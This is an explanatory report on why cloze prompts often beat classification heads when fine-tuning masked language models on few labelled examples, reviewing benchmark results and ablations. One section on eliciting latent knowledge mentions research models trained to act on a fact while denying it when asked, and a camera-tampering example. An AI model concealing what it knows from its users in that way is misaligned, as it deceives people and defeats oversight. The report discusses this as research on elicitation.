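# Why cloze prompts can beat a classification head, and what that shows about the latent knowledge of language models

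## Two ways to turn a language model into a classifier

A language model is a neural network that predicts words in a text from the words around them. Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of classes, for example film reviews into positive and negative, or news stories into sport, business and politics. Since about 2018, most people who build a text classifier have started with an existing language model and adapted it with labelled examples of their task.

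The standard way to turn a language model into a classifier is to add a new output layer, called a classification head, which produces one score per class. The alternative is to keep the model's existing output layer and rewrite the task as a sentence with a gap, called a cloze prompt, so that the word the model predicts for the gap stands for the class. The name comes from the fill-in-the-gap test that Wilson Taylor introduced in 1953. With only a few dozen labelled examples, the cloze format is often much more accurate, even though both classifiers start from the same model and train on the same examples. One possible explanation is that the model could already do the task, and the new layer made that ability harder to use.

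### What pre-training leaves in the model

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, and it uses ordinary text without labels. A program splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates that vector at each layer, mixing in information from the other tokens. The last layer outputs the token's hidden vector, written h below.

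Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pre-trained a network at Google to restore hidden words. Their procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces most of these with a special mask symbol, swaps a few for random tokens and leaves a few alone, and the network has to predict the original token from the words on both sides. A network with this kind of pre-training is a masked language model. Its predictions come from a vocabulary output layer, which holds one vector w_v for every entry v in the vocabulary. The layer takes the dot product of each of these vectors with h at the masked position, which gives one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

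p(v | text) = exp(w_v · h) / Σ_u exp(w_u · h)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts every weight in the network to reduce −log p(v) for the original token, which is called the cross-entropy loss. BERT was trained this way on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept the design but trained for longer, on ten times as much text and with a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. Both of the early studies of cloze classification described below use the larger version of RoBERTa.

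Generative models such as GPT and Llama are instead trained to predict each token from the tokens before it, as in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018), the paper on the first GPT. The output layer works the same way, with one vector per vocabulary entry and a softmax over the scores, but h at any position can contain information only from the text to the left.

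Either way, pre-training produces a vector for "great" and a vector for "terrible", and it trains the network to distinguish the contexts where each word is likely. Whether a classifier uses those two vectors depends on the format.

### The classification head

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pre-trained model on labelled examples of one task, usually with all of its weights free to change. In head-based fine-tuning the builder first discards the vocabulary output layer and puts a new one in its place. BERT-style models make room for this by placing a special marker at the start of every input, whose hidden vector serves as the representation of the whole text. If W is a matrix with one row of weights per class, the classifier is

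p(class | input) = softmax(W h_start)

The training loss is still cross-entropy, but over classes instead of words. The rows of W start as random numbers because nothing in pre-training corresponds to them. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) points out that this adds 2,048 new parameters for a two-class task on RoBERTa-large, whose hidden vectors have 1,024 entries.

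The head's 2,048 parameters are few next to the 340 million of the comparable BERT model, but every prediction depends on them. With 32 labelled examples, there are 64 of these parameters to set per example. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the large BERT was sometimes unstable on their smaller datasets, even though these had far more than 32 examples. They therefore ran it several times, with a different random head and a different order of examples each time, and kept the run that did best on held-out data.

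The marker's vector is a second weakness. One of BERT's pre-training tasks used it to predict whether two passages followed each other in the original text, but Devlin and colleagues warn that without fine-tuning the vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence. Liu and colleagues dropped that task because models did as well or slightly better without it, so RoBERTa had no pre-training task that specifically trained the marker's vector. Fine-tuning with a head therefore has to train the network to produce a useful vector at the same time as it trains W to classify from it.

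### The cloze format

The cloze format needs two things from whoever sets up the task. The template is the text wrapped around the input so that the answer falls in a blank. The label words are the vocabulary words that stand for the classes. For film reviews, Gao and colleagues use a template that adds "It was ____." after the review, with "great" for the positive class and "terrible" for the negative one. The classifier compares the scores of the label words at the blank and ignores the rest of the vocabulary:

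p(class | input) = exp(w_label · h_blank) / Σ exp(w_label′ · h_blank)

The sum runs over only the label words. Both w_great and w_terrible come straight from pre-training, so the format adds no new parameters. The blank is the model's own mask symbol, so the model also receives the kind of input it saw in pre-training. Prompt-based fine-tuning then trains the whole model on labelled examples, using this formula and the same loss as before.

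The same method works for tasks other than sentiment classification. To decide whether two sentences agree, one can write "Mia likes pie? ____, Mia hates pie." and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" in the blank.

Take the review "No reason to watch it." and suppose that nobody has fine-tuned anything yet. The numbers that follow are invented.

In the cloze format the model receives "No reason to watch it. It was ____." Say the score for "terrible" at the blank is 7.1 and the score for "great" is 5.1. Then

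p(negative) = e^7.1 / (e^7.1 + e^5.1) ≈ 1212 / (1212 + 164) ≈ 0.88

and p(positive) ≈ 0.12. Neither word need be the model's first choice. Over the full vocabulary "terrible" might have a probability of 4% and "great" one of 0.54%, with "boring" and "awful" ahead of both. Restricting the softmax to two words keeps only the ratio between them, which is still about 7.4 to 1.

In the head format, the model receives the bare review, and two rows of random weights multiply the marker's vector to produce a score for each class. Suppose the scores are 0.3 for positive and 0.1 for negative. Then p(positive) ≈ 0.55, which is the wrong answer. With a different draw of random weights, the scores might be −0.2 and 0.4, giving p(negative) ≈ 0.65. This answer is right only by luck, because nothing connects either row to its class before training.

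Before training, then, the cloze classifier may already favour the correct label, while the head can do so only by chance. In the first of the two draws, the head's loss on this review is −ln 0.45 ≈ 0.80, slightly worse than a 50/50 guess (0.69). The cloze classifier's loss is −ln 0.88 ≈ 0.13, but I chose its scores to favour "terrible".

 How often a real model leans the right way is a matter for measurement.

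### From text completion to Pattern-Exploiting Training

Word prediction has been used for classification since the first GPT. In the 2018 GPT paper, Radford and colleagues added the word "very" to the end of each film review and compared the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. This was zero-shot use because the model had seen no labelled examples of the task. OpenAI reported about 80% accuracy, on a par with classic baselines. Networks with random weights did no better than chance on such tests, so the ability came from pre-training rather than the network's architecture.

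A year later Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, applied the approach to a larger model, GPT-2, and to harder tasks. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article and let the model continue. Removing this prompt lowered the score by 6.4 points, but even with it the model only just beat picking three sentences from the article at random. The prompt clearly changed what the model did, but the model had little skill at summarizing for it to bring out. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) then tested GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with an instruction alone and with worked examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. "Few-shot" in that paper means that the model reads examples while its weights stay fixed. In work on fine-tuning, and in the rest of this report, it means that a small number of labelled examples,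 usually 16 per class, are used to change the weights.

Schick and Schütze combined prompts with fine-tuning in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2020), which introduced Pattern-Exploiting Training (PET). They call the template a "pattern" and the mapping from classes to label words a "verbalizer". PET starts from the problem that some templates work far better than others, and someone with ten labelled examples can't reliably find out which.

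PET uses several templates at once. For restaurant reviews with one to five stars, Schick and Schütze wrote four, including "All in all, it was ____." and "In summary, the restaurant is ____.", with label words running from "terrible" to "great". They fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each template on the few labelled examples. The training objective includes a small share of the original masked-word loss to keep the model from losing its general command of language. The copies then score a large collection of unlabelled texts, and their scores are averaged into a soft label for each text, such as 0.8 positive and 0.2 negative. Templates that did better on the labelled examples before any training count for more in the average. Finally, a fresh model with a classification head is trained on the soft-labelled texts as an ordinary classifier. In an iterated version, iPET, the copies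 label data for one another over several rounds, each with five times as many examples as the last.

PET is a good way to build a classifier, but the paper's comparison with a head-based baseline doesn't show how much the prompt contributes. The baseline learns from the labelled examples alone, whereas PET also uses unlabelled text, an ensemble of models and an auxiliary loss, any of which could account for a difference in accuracy. PET's final classifier also has a head and uses no template, so a head can evidently learn what the prompted models produce once it has enough labelled text.

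Gao and colleagues removed most of the extras. They use no unlabelled text, only the few labelled examples and an equally small set for choosing the training settings. They add worked examples to the input and search for prompts automatically, but they also report results for plain prompt-based fine-tuning with a hand-written template, which is much closer to a fair test of the format.

### Latent knowledge and elicitation

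Latent knowledge is information in a model's weights or internal states that its ordinary output may not show. Elicitation is getting the model to use or report information it already has, rather than teaching it something new. The phrase "eliciting latent knowledge" comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. Its example is a model that predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief is going to tamper with the camera so that the picture looks normal, a good enough model must represent the tampering to predict the picture correctly, but the predicted picture won't reveal it. The problem is to train the model to report the tampering.

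Sometimes researchers can be sure that a model knows a fact because they trained it on that fact. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to act on a fact, such as the user being a woman, while denying it when asked. The most effective way to elicit the fact was to write the beginning of a reply and have the model complete it, a method closely related to cloze prompting.

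Nobody has that assurance with an ordinary pre-trained model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical in zero-shot tests, and that accuracy rises with more training data in both cases. They also separate learning the format of an answer from learning the capability behind it. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might correctly reply "4" or "a simple addition problem". One example is enough to show the model which kind of answer is wanted, but it doesn't teach the model arithmetic.

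Film reviews are a less clear case, because a prompt can also supply information. Schick and Schütze describe three short restaurant reviews, two with meaningless labels and the third without one. A reader cannot tell from the labels alone whether the task is about the quality of the food or about prices, but a sentence describing the task resolves this. A template may help partly in the same way, by specifying the question that 32 bare labels leave partly open, and this would help a person too. But a specification is only useful to a system that can act on it. If adding "It was ____." improves a model's performance before any of its weights change, the model may already have had the ability to judge the review.

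## How much accuracy the cloze format gains, and where it loses

Two studies compared head-based and prompt-based fine-tuning on the same pre-trained model, RoBERTa-large. Gao and colleagues (2020) fixed the number of labelled examples at 16 per class and measured the difference in accuracy on 15 tasks. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, varied the number of examples from ten to the full dataset and measured how many more the head needs to reach the same accuracy. RoBERTa-large has 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so these results are about the masked language models of that time. The comparisons are useful because little differs between the two methods apart from the use of a head or a prompt.

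### Sixteen examples per class

For each task, Gao and colleagues drew five random training sets and trained a model in both formats on each one. They chose the learning rate, batch size and stopping point using a development set, a separate labelled sample of the same size. The cloze scores below come from one hand-written template per task, not from their full system. Brackets give the standard deviation over the five training sets.

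| Task | What the classifier decides | Head | Cloze | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or neither | 48.4 (4.8) | 77.2 (3.7) | +28.8 |
| MNLI | the same, on more varied text | 45.8 (6.4) | 68.3 (2.3) | +22.5 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are in meaning | 53.5 (8.5) | 71.0 (7.0) | +17.5 |
| RTE | whether a second sentence follows from the first | 54.4 (3.9) | 69.1 (3.6) | +14.7 |
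| CR | whether a product review is positive | 75.8 (3.2) | 90.3 (1.0) | +14.5 |
| MPQA | whether a short phrase is positive | 72.0 (3.8) | 84.7 (2.2) | +12.7 |
| SST-2 | whether a film review is positive | 81.4 (3.8) | 92.7 (0.9) | +11.3 |
| MR | the same, on another set of reviews | 76.9 (5.9) | 87.0 (1.2) | +10.1 |
| QQP | whether two questions mean the same | 60.7 (4.3) | 65.5 (5.3) | +4.8 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 60.2 (6.5) | 64.5 (4.2) | +4.3 |
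| SST-5 | which of five grades a film review gives | 43.9 (2.0) | 47.4 (2.5) | +3.5 |
| Subj | whether a sentence is subjective | 90.8 (1.8) | 91.2 (1.1) | +0.4 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences are paraphrases | 76.6 (2.5) | 74.5 (5.3) | −2.1 |
| TREC | what kind of answer a question asks for | 88.8 (2.1) | 84.8 (5.1) | −4.0 |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 33.9 (14.3) | 9.3 (7.3) | −24.6 |

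Most rows show accuracy in per cent. MRPC and QQP use the F1 score, which penalizes both missed positives and false positives. STS-B and CoLA use correlations multiplied by 100, where zero means no better than chance.

The cloze format wins on 12 of the 15 tasks, and the median gain is 10.1 points. The average gain of 11 points that Gao and colleagues highlight is for their full system. The hand-written prompt alone gains 7.6 points on average, though this average mixes different kinds of score, and CoLA lowers it considerably.

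On the tasks where the cloze format gains the most, the classification head has learned very little. Always picking the most common class gets 33.8% on SNLI, 32.7% on MNLI and 52.7% on RTE, where the head's 54.4% is only 1.7 points better. On SST-2, a cloze classifier trained on 32 reviews comes within 2.3 points of a head trained on all 6,920, but on SNLI it is still 15 points short of the full-data score. The cloze format gives the model a much better start, but on the harder tasks the model still has much to learn from labeled examples.

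How much the cloze format helps also depends on the pre-trained model. Gao and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with BERT-large, which had less pre-training than RoBERTa. The gain over the head shrank from 11.3 points to 6.1 on SST-2 and from 28.8 to 7.8 on SNLI. On these two tasks the head scored about the same with both models (79.5 with BERT and 81.4 with RoBERTa on SST-2, 51.4 and 48.4 on SNLI), so the cloze classifier benefited from RoBERTa's better pre-training and the head mostly did not. The pattern is milder on MRPC, where switching to RoBERTa raised the cloze score by 7.7 points and the head's by 2.2. On TREC the head improved more than the cloze classifier, by 8.5 points compared with 5.8. Three of the four results are what one would expect if the head has trouble using what the model learned in pre-training, but four tasks and two models are thin evidence, and TREC counts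 against this explanation.

A second group, Karimi Mahabadi, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2022), reran much of this comparison in *PERFECT*, again using RoBERTa-large with 16 examples per class. On six single-sentence tasks, their head averaged 76.0 and the best hand-written prompt 80.8, close to Gao and colleagues' averages of 76.3 and 82.2 on the same tasks. On sentence-pair tasks, averaged over several templates, the prompt beat the head by only 3.3 points on RTE and scored lower than the head on both paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP.

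### The gain counted in training examples

Measuring the accuracy gap at one training-set size doesn't show how long the gap lasts as the training set grows, so Le Scao and Rush trained RoBERTa-large on 10, 15, 20, 32, 50 and more examples, up to the full dataset. They used MNLI and seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of harder language problems, and ran each setting four times, for 1,892 runs in all.

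Their measure starts from two learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples for each format. They take the band of accuracies that both curves cover, find the area between the curves inside the band, and divide it by the band's height. If the band runs from a to b, and n(y) is the number of examples a format needs to reach accuracy y, then

advantage = 1/(b − a) × ∫ [n_head(y) − n_prompt(y)] dy, taken from a to b

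The prompt's advantage is the average number of additional examples the head needs to match it across a band of accuracies. In an invented example, the head reaches 60% accuracy with 100 examples, 70% with 300 and 80% with 700, while the prompted model needs 20, 100 and 400. The head therefore needs 80 more examples at 60%, 200 more at 70% and 300 more at 80%. With straight lines between these points, the area between the curves is 10 × (80 + 200)/2 + 10 × (200 + 300)/2 = 3,900. Dividing by the 20 points between 60% and 80% gives an advantage of 195 examples.

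The upper half of the band accounts for 2,500 of those 3,900 units. Learning curves flatten as they rise, so a small difference in accuracy near the top can correspond to many examples, and the measure counts them in full.

Le Scao and Rush computed the advantage in more than one way. In their main results, each point on a curve is the best score from any run with that many examples or fewer. In an appendix, they use the mean of the runs instead.

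| Task | What the classifier decides | Advantage, best run | Advantage, mean of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | as above | 3,506 ± 536 | 4,526 ± 266 |
| BoolQ | the answer to a yes/no question about a passage | 752 ± 46 | 1,139 ± 285 |
| MultiRC | whether a proposed answer about a passage is right | 384 ± 378 | 399 ± 77 |
| COPA | which of two causes or effects is more plausible | 288 ± 242 | 292 ± 212 |
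| RTE | as above | 282 ± 34 | 72 ± 71 |
| WSC | what a pronoun refers to | 281 ± 137 | −490 ± 402 |
| CB | whether a text supports or contradicts a claim, or neither | 90 ± 2 | 81 ± 2 |
| WiC | whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | −424 ± 74 | 447 ± 190 |

The first column of results, which is the one people quote, shows the prompt ahead on every task except WiC, but some of its estimates are weak. The error margins on COPA and MultiRC are nearly as large as the estimates. On MultiRC, the head never learned to do more than pick the most common class, so the two curves' accuracy ranges overlap too little for the usual comparison, and Le Scao and Rush used the whole region between the curves as a lower bound on the prompt's advantage. They computed the error margins by leaving out one head run and one prompt run at a time. These combinations share most of their runs, so the margins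 probably understate the uncertainty.

In the second column, WiC turns from a loss into a gain, WSC turns from a gain into a loss, and most of the advantage on RTE disappears. Le Scao and Rush explain that the scores are heavily skewed: most runs do reasonably well and a few fail badly, which lowers the mean without affecting the maximum. The best-run column is more relevant to someone who can train several times and recognize the good run, while the mean is more relevant to someone who trains once. MNLI, BoolQ and CB show a clear advantage in both columns, but I would put little weight on whether WiC or WSC shows a gain or a loss.

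These figures also slightly favor the prompt, because Le Scao and Rush tried two or three templates per task and reported the best one, while a head doesn't use a template. The templates' curves mostly overlapped, except on BoolQ at small sizes, so picking the best template can't account for much of the advantage on MNLI.

Whether the advantage matters in practice depends on how much data there is. CB has about 250 training examples, so a prompt worth 90 of them helps a lot. On MNLI, the average advantage of 3,506 examples is less than 1% of the 392,702 available. Le Scao and Rush note that on large datasets the prompt still reduces the number of examples needed but adds less accuracy. Gao and colleagues found that the gap also narrows on SNLI, where the two learning curves meet at around 256 examples per class, or 768 in total. (Their upper curve is for the full system, which includes worked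 examples in the input, not for the plain template.) This can be consistent with an average advantage of thousands of examples on the very similar MNLI, because where the curve is flat, a difference in accuracy too small to see on a plot can still be worth thousands of examples.

### Where the head does as well or better

The cloze format loses most clearly on CoLA, where it scores 9.3, only a little above chance, against 33.9 for the classification head. Gao and colleagues attribute this to inputs that may be ungrammatical and so lie outside the distribution of text the model learned to predict, but they did not test this explanation. The template may also contribute. It adds "This is ____." after the sentence, with "correct" and "incorrect" as label words. People who write "This is incorrect" after a sentence usually mean that the sentence is false, so the template may prompt the model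 to judge truth instead of grammaticality. That is conjecture, but it fits the near-chance score. Templates that Gao and colleagues found by automatic search raised the score to 14.0, still far below the head's.

TREC and MRPC involve ordinary text, and the difficulty there seems to be finding a natural blank. The TREC template puts the label before the question, as in "Human: Who wrote Hamlet?", which few people would write. The MRPC template puts "Yes" or "No" between the two sentences. Gao and colleagues say that strong templates for these tasks are less intuitive to construct, and that their method is favoured when the task reads naturally as a fill-in-the-blank problem, the inputs are fairly short, and there are few classes (TREC has six).

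A searched template or a larger development set recovers most of these losses. The searched template raises the cloze score on TREC from 84.8 to 88.2, compared with 88.8 for the head. With a development set ten times larger, the hand-written template nearly matches the head on TREC (89.3 to 89.4) and beats it on MRPC (80.9 to 79.6). But a second group, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, also found that the head did better with little data on TREC (87.6 to 85.8), Subj and MRPC.

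WiC looks like another case of an awkward blank. Its templates contain the question of whether a word "has the same meaning in both sentences", which ordinary prose seldom poses and answers. This explanation is also conjecture, and a result in *FewNLU* counts against it. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a larger masked language model, DeBERTa, on WiC with 32 examples. The head scored 54.1% and the prompt 67.2%. With ALBERT, both stayed near 50%, or chance. If the wording were unsuitable, it should not have helped DeBERTa by 13 points. The prompt's advantage on WiC seems to depend largely on whether the model can do the task at all.

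### Was the comparison fair?

The most serious objection is that a prompt can look "worth many examples" partly because someone tuned it on many examples, as Perez, Kiela and Cho argued in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021). If a researcher tests ten templates on a thousand labelled reviews and then reports the best one's accuracy "with 32 examples", the example count should also include those thousand reviews.

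Perez and colleagues tested what happens without the extra labels. They gave GPT-style models five labelled examples and several candidate prompts for retrieving facts, then picked a prompt by cross-validation, scoring each candidate on examples held back from the five. The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points worse than the best ones and only slightly better than a random pick. They also used 32 examples to choose the training length and one other setting for ADAPET, a refinement of PET that fine-tunes on labelled examples alone. Its SuperGLUE average was 73.0, against 77.2 with the settings that did best on the large validation sets. The average setting would have given 73.9.

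So careless selection can inflate a prompt's score by several points. However, Perez and colleagues did not train a classification head, which also has settings to choose. Their result shows that published few-shot scores were too high, but not how much of the gap between the formats was an artefact.

The objection applies differently to the two studies at the start of this section. Le Scao and Rush kept 50 to 500 labelled examples for development even when they trained on ten, and their templates came from Schick and Schütze's earlier work on the same benchmark. Gao and colleagues were stricter and kept their development sets no larger than their training sets. But they used SST-2 and SNLI for pilot experiments while building the method, and its best-known gains are on those two tasks. They then reused the same templates on MNLI, MR and CR without that tuning, and the gains were still 10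 points or more.

Gao and colleagues also checked the effect of development data directly. With none at all, and settings copied from Schick and Schütze, the cloze format led by 12.6 points on SST-2 and 26.1 on SNLI. With development sets ten times the size of the training set, it led by 9.5 and 27.7. On these two tasks the lead barely depends on how much data the researchers had for choosing settings. (The copied settings came from work on prompts, so they may have suited the head less well.)

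Zheng and colleagues offer the best answer to the objection. They repeatedly split a small labelled set in half, trained on one half and chose all settings, including the template, on the other. Neither format had any other labels. On seven SuperGLUE tasks with 32 training examples, ALBERT averaged 53.7 with a classification head and 70.7 with a prompt, while DeBERTa averaged 60.1 with a head and 79.0 with a prompt. These gaps of about 17 and 19 points are far larger than the roughly 4 points ADAPET lost through poor selection.

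Their comparison also favours prompts, because the search for good settings covered up to 48 combinations per task for the prompted models, which had as many as six templates to try, and only four for the head. The template was the most influential setting. In a preliminary test on RTE with 64 labelled examples, accuracy ranged from 61% to 80% depending on the template alone. Since the search used only the small labelled set, I would count it as a legitimate advantage of prompts, but the 17 and 19 points measure the combined effect of using a prompt and searching for a good one.

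In *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, Schick and Schütze (2021) replied to Perez and colleagues by showing that one can avoid choosing a single prompt. They wrote 23 templates for each of three tasks, trained a model on each template, and combined the models with PET. With 10 or 100 labelled examples and no development set, the combination beat even the best single template, and four templates did nearly as well as 23. They then entered RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical tasks with 50 labelled examples each and hidden test labels, which makes tuning on a large development set impossible. PET scored 69.6, against 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for non-expert humans. T-Few, a later prompt-based method introduced in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022), reached 75.8. These scores show that prompts work under strict conditions, but they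 don't isolate the effect of the cloze format, because PET also learns from unlabelled texts and T-Few starts from a model already trained on many prompted tasks.

The classification heads in these comparisons may also have been badly trained, because head-based fine-tuning is unstable on small datasets. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) traced failed runs partly to vanishing gradients, where the training signal shrinks to almost nothing early on and the model stops learning. Small datasets alone did not explain the failures, and a simple change to the training recipe made them much rarer. If the comparisons did not use that recipe, the cloze format might only be outperforming failed runs.

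Le Scao and Rush did follow its advice, with a low learning rate and at least 250 training steps. They also report results for the best run alone, which excludes most of the failures. By that measure, the cloze format's advantage is about a quarter smaller on MNLI and about a third smaller on BoolQ, so instability accounts for part of the gain on those tasks but not most of it.

### Few-shot classifiers without prompts

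A fair test of the classification head should also include better ways to train it. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues, 2022) introduced SetFit, which uses no template or label words. SetFit starts with a sentence encoder, a model further trained to give sentences of similar meaning similar vectors. It first fine-tunes the encoder on pairs of labelled examples, pulling their vectors together if they share a class and pushing them apart if they don't. Sixteen examples yield 120 different pairs, so the encoder has far more pairs to train on than there are labelled examples. SetFit then fits a small classification head, a logistic regression, to the resulting vectors.

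With eight examples per class, SetFit averaged 62.3 across five datasets, compared with 58.3 for ADAPET, the prompted method, and 43.0 for RoBERTa-large fine-tuned with a standard classification head. With 64 examples per class, the averages were 75.3, 73.8 and 69.7, so the gaps narrowed here too. ADAPET still beat SetFit on sentiment, for example by 91.0 to 88.5 on product reviews with eight examples per class. SetFit did better on spam detection, where ADAPET scored 85.1, about the same as the standard head's 85.0.

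The methods use different base models, and SetFit's encoder has had extra training on sentence pairs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the format. Still, SetFit's head is also new and has to learn from the same few labels, yet it works well, which shows that a new output layer can succeed with few labels. The standard head may do badly mainly because it has to read the start marker's vector.

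Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues developed another method without hand-written prompts, called PERFECT. It keeps the mask symbol but adds no template, and it replaces the label words with new vectors that start out random. It freezes the pre-trained weights and trains these vectors along with small modules inserted between the layers. On the six single-sentence tasks it averaged 81.6, slightly above the best hand-written prompt and more than five points above the standard head. On TREC, where the head had scored higher than the prompt, PERFECT scored higher than both, with 90.6. PERFECT differs from the standard head in several ways, so the result doesn't show which difference helped, but it does show that a classifier can match the cloze format's accuracy without any meaningful words in the prompt.

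Recent work mostly makes other comparisons. *It's All in The [MASK]* (2025) uses the masked-word output layer of ModernBERT, a newer masked language model, as a classifier after instruction training. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) compares a new head trained with LoRA (which updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole model), SetFit, and a 3-billion-parameter generative model that reads labelled examples in its prompt without any training. The new head did worse than SetFit at every training size on two tasks with 77 and 150 classes, where it had the most new weights to learn. The prompted generative model, tested on TREC and on news topics, had an advantage at the smallest training sizes, but by ten examples per class at least one trained classifier had caught up with it on each dataset.

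## Which part of the prompt produces the gain

Replacing a classification head with a cloze prompt changes three things. Each class gets a label word whose meaning fits it. The input gets extra text, which may explain the task. And the model predicts from a blank through its pre-trained output layer, instead of from the start marker through a new layer. Any of these changes could account for the higher accuracy. To test each one, researchers can remove it, retrain the model and measure how much of the gain remains.

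### Changing the label words

For film reviews, Gao and colleagues changed only the label words, keeping the template "It was ____." and the rest of the setup from their main comparison.

| Word for positive / word for negative | Accuracy on SST-2 |
|---|---|
| great / terrible | 92.7 (0.9) |
| good / bad | 92.5 (1.0) |
| cat / dog | 91.5 (1.4) |
| dog / cat | 86.2 (5.4) |
| terrible / great | 83.2 (6.9) |
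| classification head | 81.4 (3.8) |

With "cat" for positive and "dog" for negative, the classifier loses only 1.2 points. It loses another 5.3 when the two words are exchanged, so the first result alone understates how much meaning matters. RoBERTa apparently associates "cat" slightly with good reviews, which Gao and colleagues cannot explain. The average of the two assignments, about 88.9, is a fairer estimate for words with no relevant meaning. That is still some 7.5 points above the classification head, or two-thirds of the full gain of 11.3.

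Swapping "great" and "terrible" is a harsher test, because training has to reverse an association instead of building a new one. The result is 1.8 points above the head, but the runs vary too widely for that difference to mean much. On SNLI, where the classifier decides how two sentences relate, changing "Yes/Maybe/No" to "Maybe/No/Yes" lowers accuracy from 77.2 to 60.6. The head scores 48.4, so the cloze format keeps about 40% of its gain even with the wrong words.

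Le Scao and Rush replaced the label words with random first names and measured the effect as a number of training examples. They left out COPA and WSC, where the answer is not a single word from a fixed set. The figures below use the best run at each training-set size.

| Task | Advantage over the head, real label words | Advantage over the head, first names | Examples lost by using first names |
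|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,506 ± 536 | 3,355 ± 612 | 150 ± 252 |
| BoolQ | 752 ± 46 | 453 ± 90 | 299 ± 81 |
| MultiRC | 384 ± 378 | 309 ± 320 | 74 ± 56 |
| CB | 90 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 | 78 ± 2 |
| RTE | 282 ± 34 | −122 ± 62 | 404 ± 68 |
| WiC | −424 ± 74 | −70 ± 160 | −354 ± 166 |

With first names as the answer words, the prompt keeps about 96% of its advantage over the head on MNLI but only 13% on CB, and on RTE it does worse than the head. The difference probably comes from the amount of training data, and can't come from the kind of task, since all three involve judging how one text bears on another. RTE has about 2,500 training examples and CB about 250, a tiny fraction of what MNLI has. A model has to use some of its examples to learn which name stands for which class, and using a few hundred this way matters little on MNLI but a lot on RTE. Le Scao and Rush also interpret their learning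 curves to mean that, with more data, the model adapts to the arbitrary words and keeps whatever benefit the template brings.

The 96% figure is not a useful guide for someone with 50 labelled MNLI examples, because most of the 3,506 examples come from higher accuracies, where the model has already learned the names. WiC shows the opposite pattern to the other tasks, but its estimates are too unstable to be strong evidence.

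Webson and Pavlick (2021) ran a larger test of label words in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, trying 13 sets, mainly on RTE. Swapping "yes" and "no" lowered ALBERT's median accuracy by 22.2 points with 32 training examples and a fixed template. With arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog", models often struggled to reach 60% even after 64 examples. Models also learned more slowly with sensible substitutes such as "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", and the gap closed only at 256 examples.

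So "cat" and "dog" work almost perfectly for film reviews and badly for entailment. The classification head's results suggest why. With 16 examples per class, it does fairly well on the reviews but barely beats chance on RTE, the entailment task. Well-chosen words add little when a model can learn the distinction from a few examples with bare labels, but "yes" and "no" may point it to the right distinction when it can't. The studies used different models, though, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

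### The template as an instruction

People often say that prompts work because the template specifies the task, as an instruction would for a person. To test this, Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates for entailment, all before running the evaluation so that they could not pick favourable ones.

The instructive templates phrase the task correctly as a question, such as "Can we infer that…?" The irrelevant ones put an unrelated remark between the two sentences, such as "Single-family zoning is bad for American cities." Some misleading templates describe a related task ("Can that be paraphrased as…?"), and others describe a very different one ("Is this French?"). The null templates contain only the two sentences and the blank. Every template in this comparison uses "yes" and "no" as label words.

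The table gives median accuracy on RTE. T5 is a Google model that takes one text as input and generates another. T0 and T0++ are versions of T5 trained further on dozens of tasks written as prompts, none of which were entailment tasks. GPT-3 just gets its 16 examples in the prompt, while the other models are trained on theirs.

| Model | Examples | Instructive | Irrelevant | Misleading, related task | Misleading, unrelated task | Null |
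|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 32 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 65.2 | 70.8 | 63.2 |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 32 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 60.1 | 61.9 | 59.4 |
| T0, 3 billion | 32 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 72.6 | 69.7 |
| T5, 11 billion | 16 | 66.8 | 64.3 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 55.6 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 16 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 75.1 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 16 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 61.7 | below 50 |

Webson and Pavlick found no significant difference between instructive templates and irrelevant ones, such as a remark about zoning, for any model given labelled examples. Some results hint at a difference. With 128 examples, the smaller T5 has a median of 80.0 with instructive templates and 74.7 with irrelevant ones, and GPT-3 shows a gap of about four points, though with only one run per template. But if the gain came mainly from explaining the task, the gap should be large and should also appear in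 ALBERT, where irrelevant templates do slightly better.

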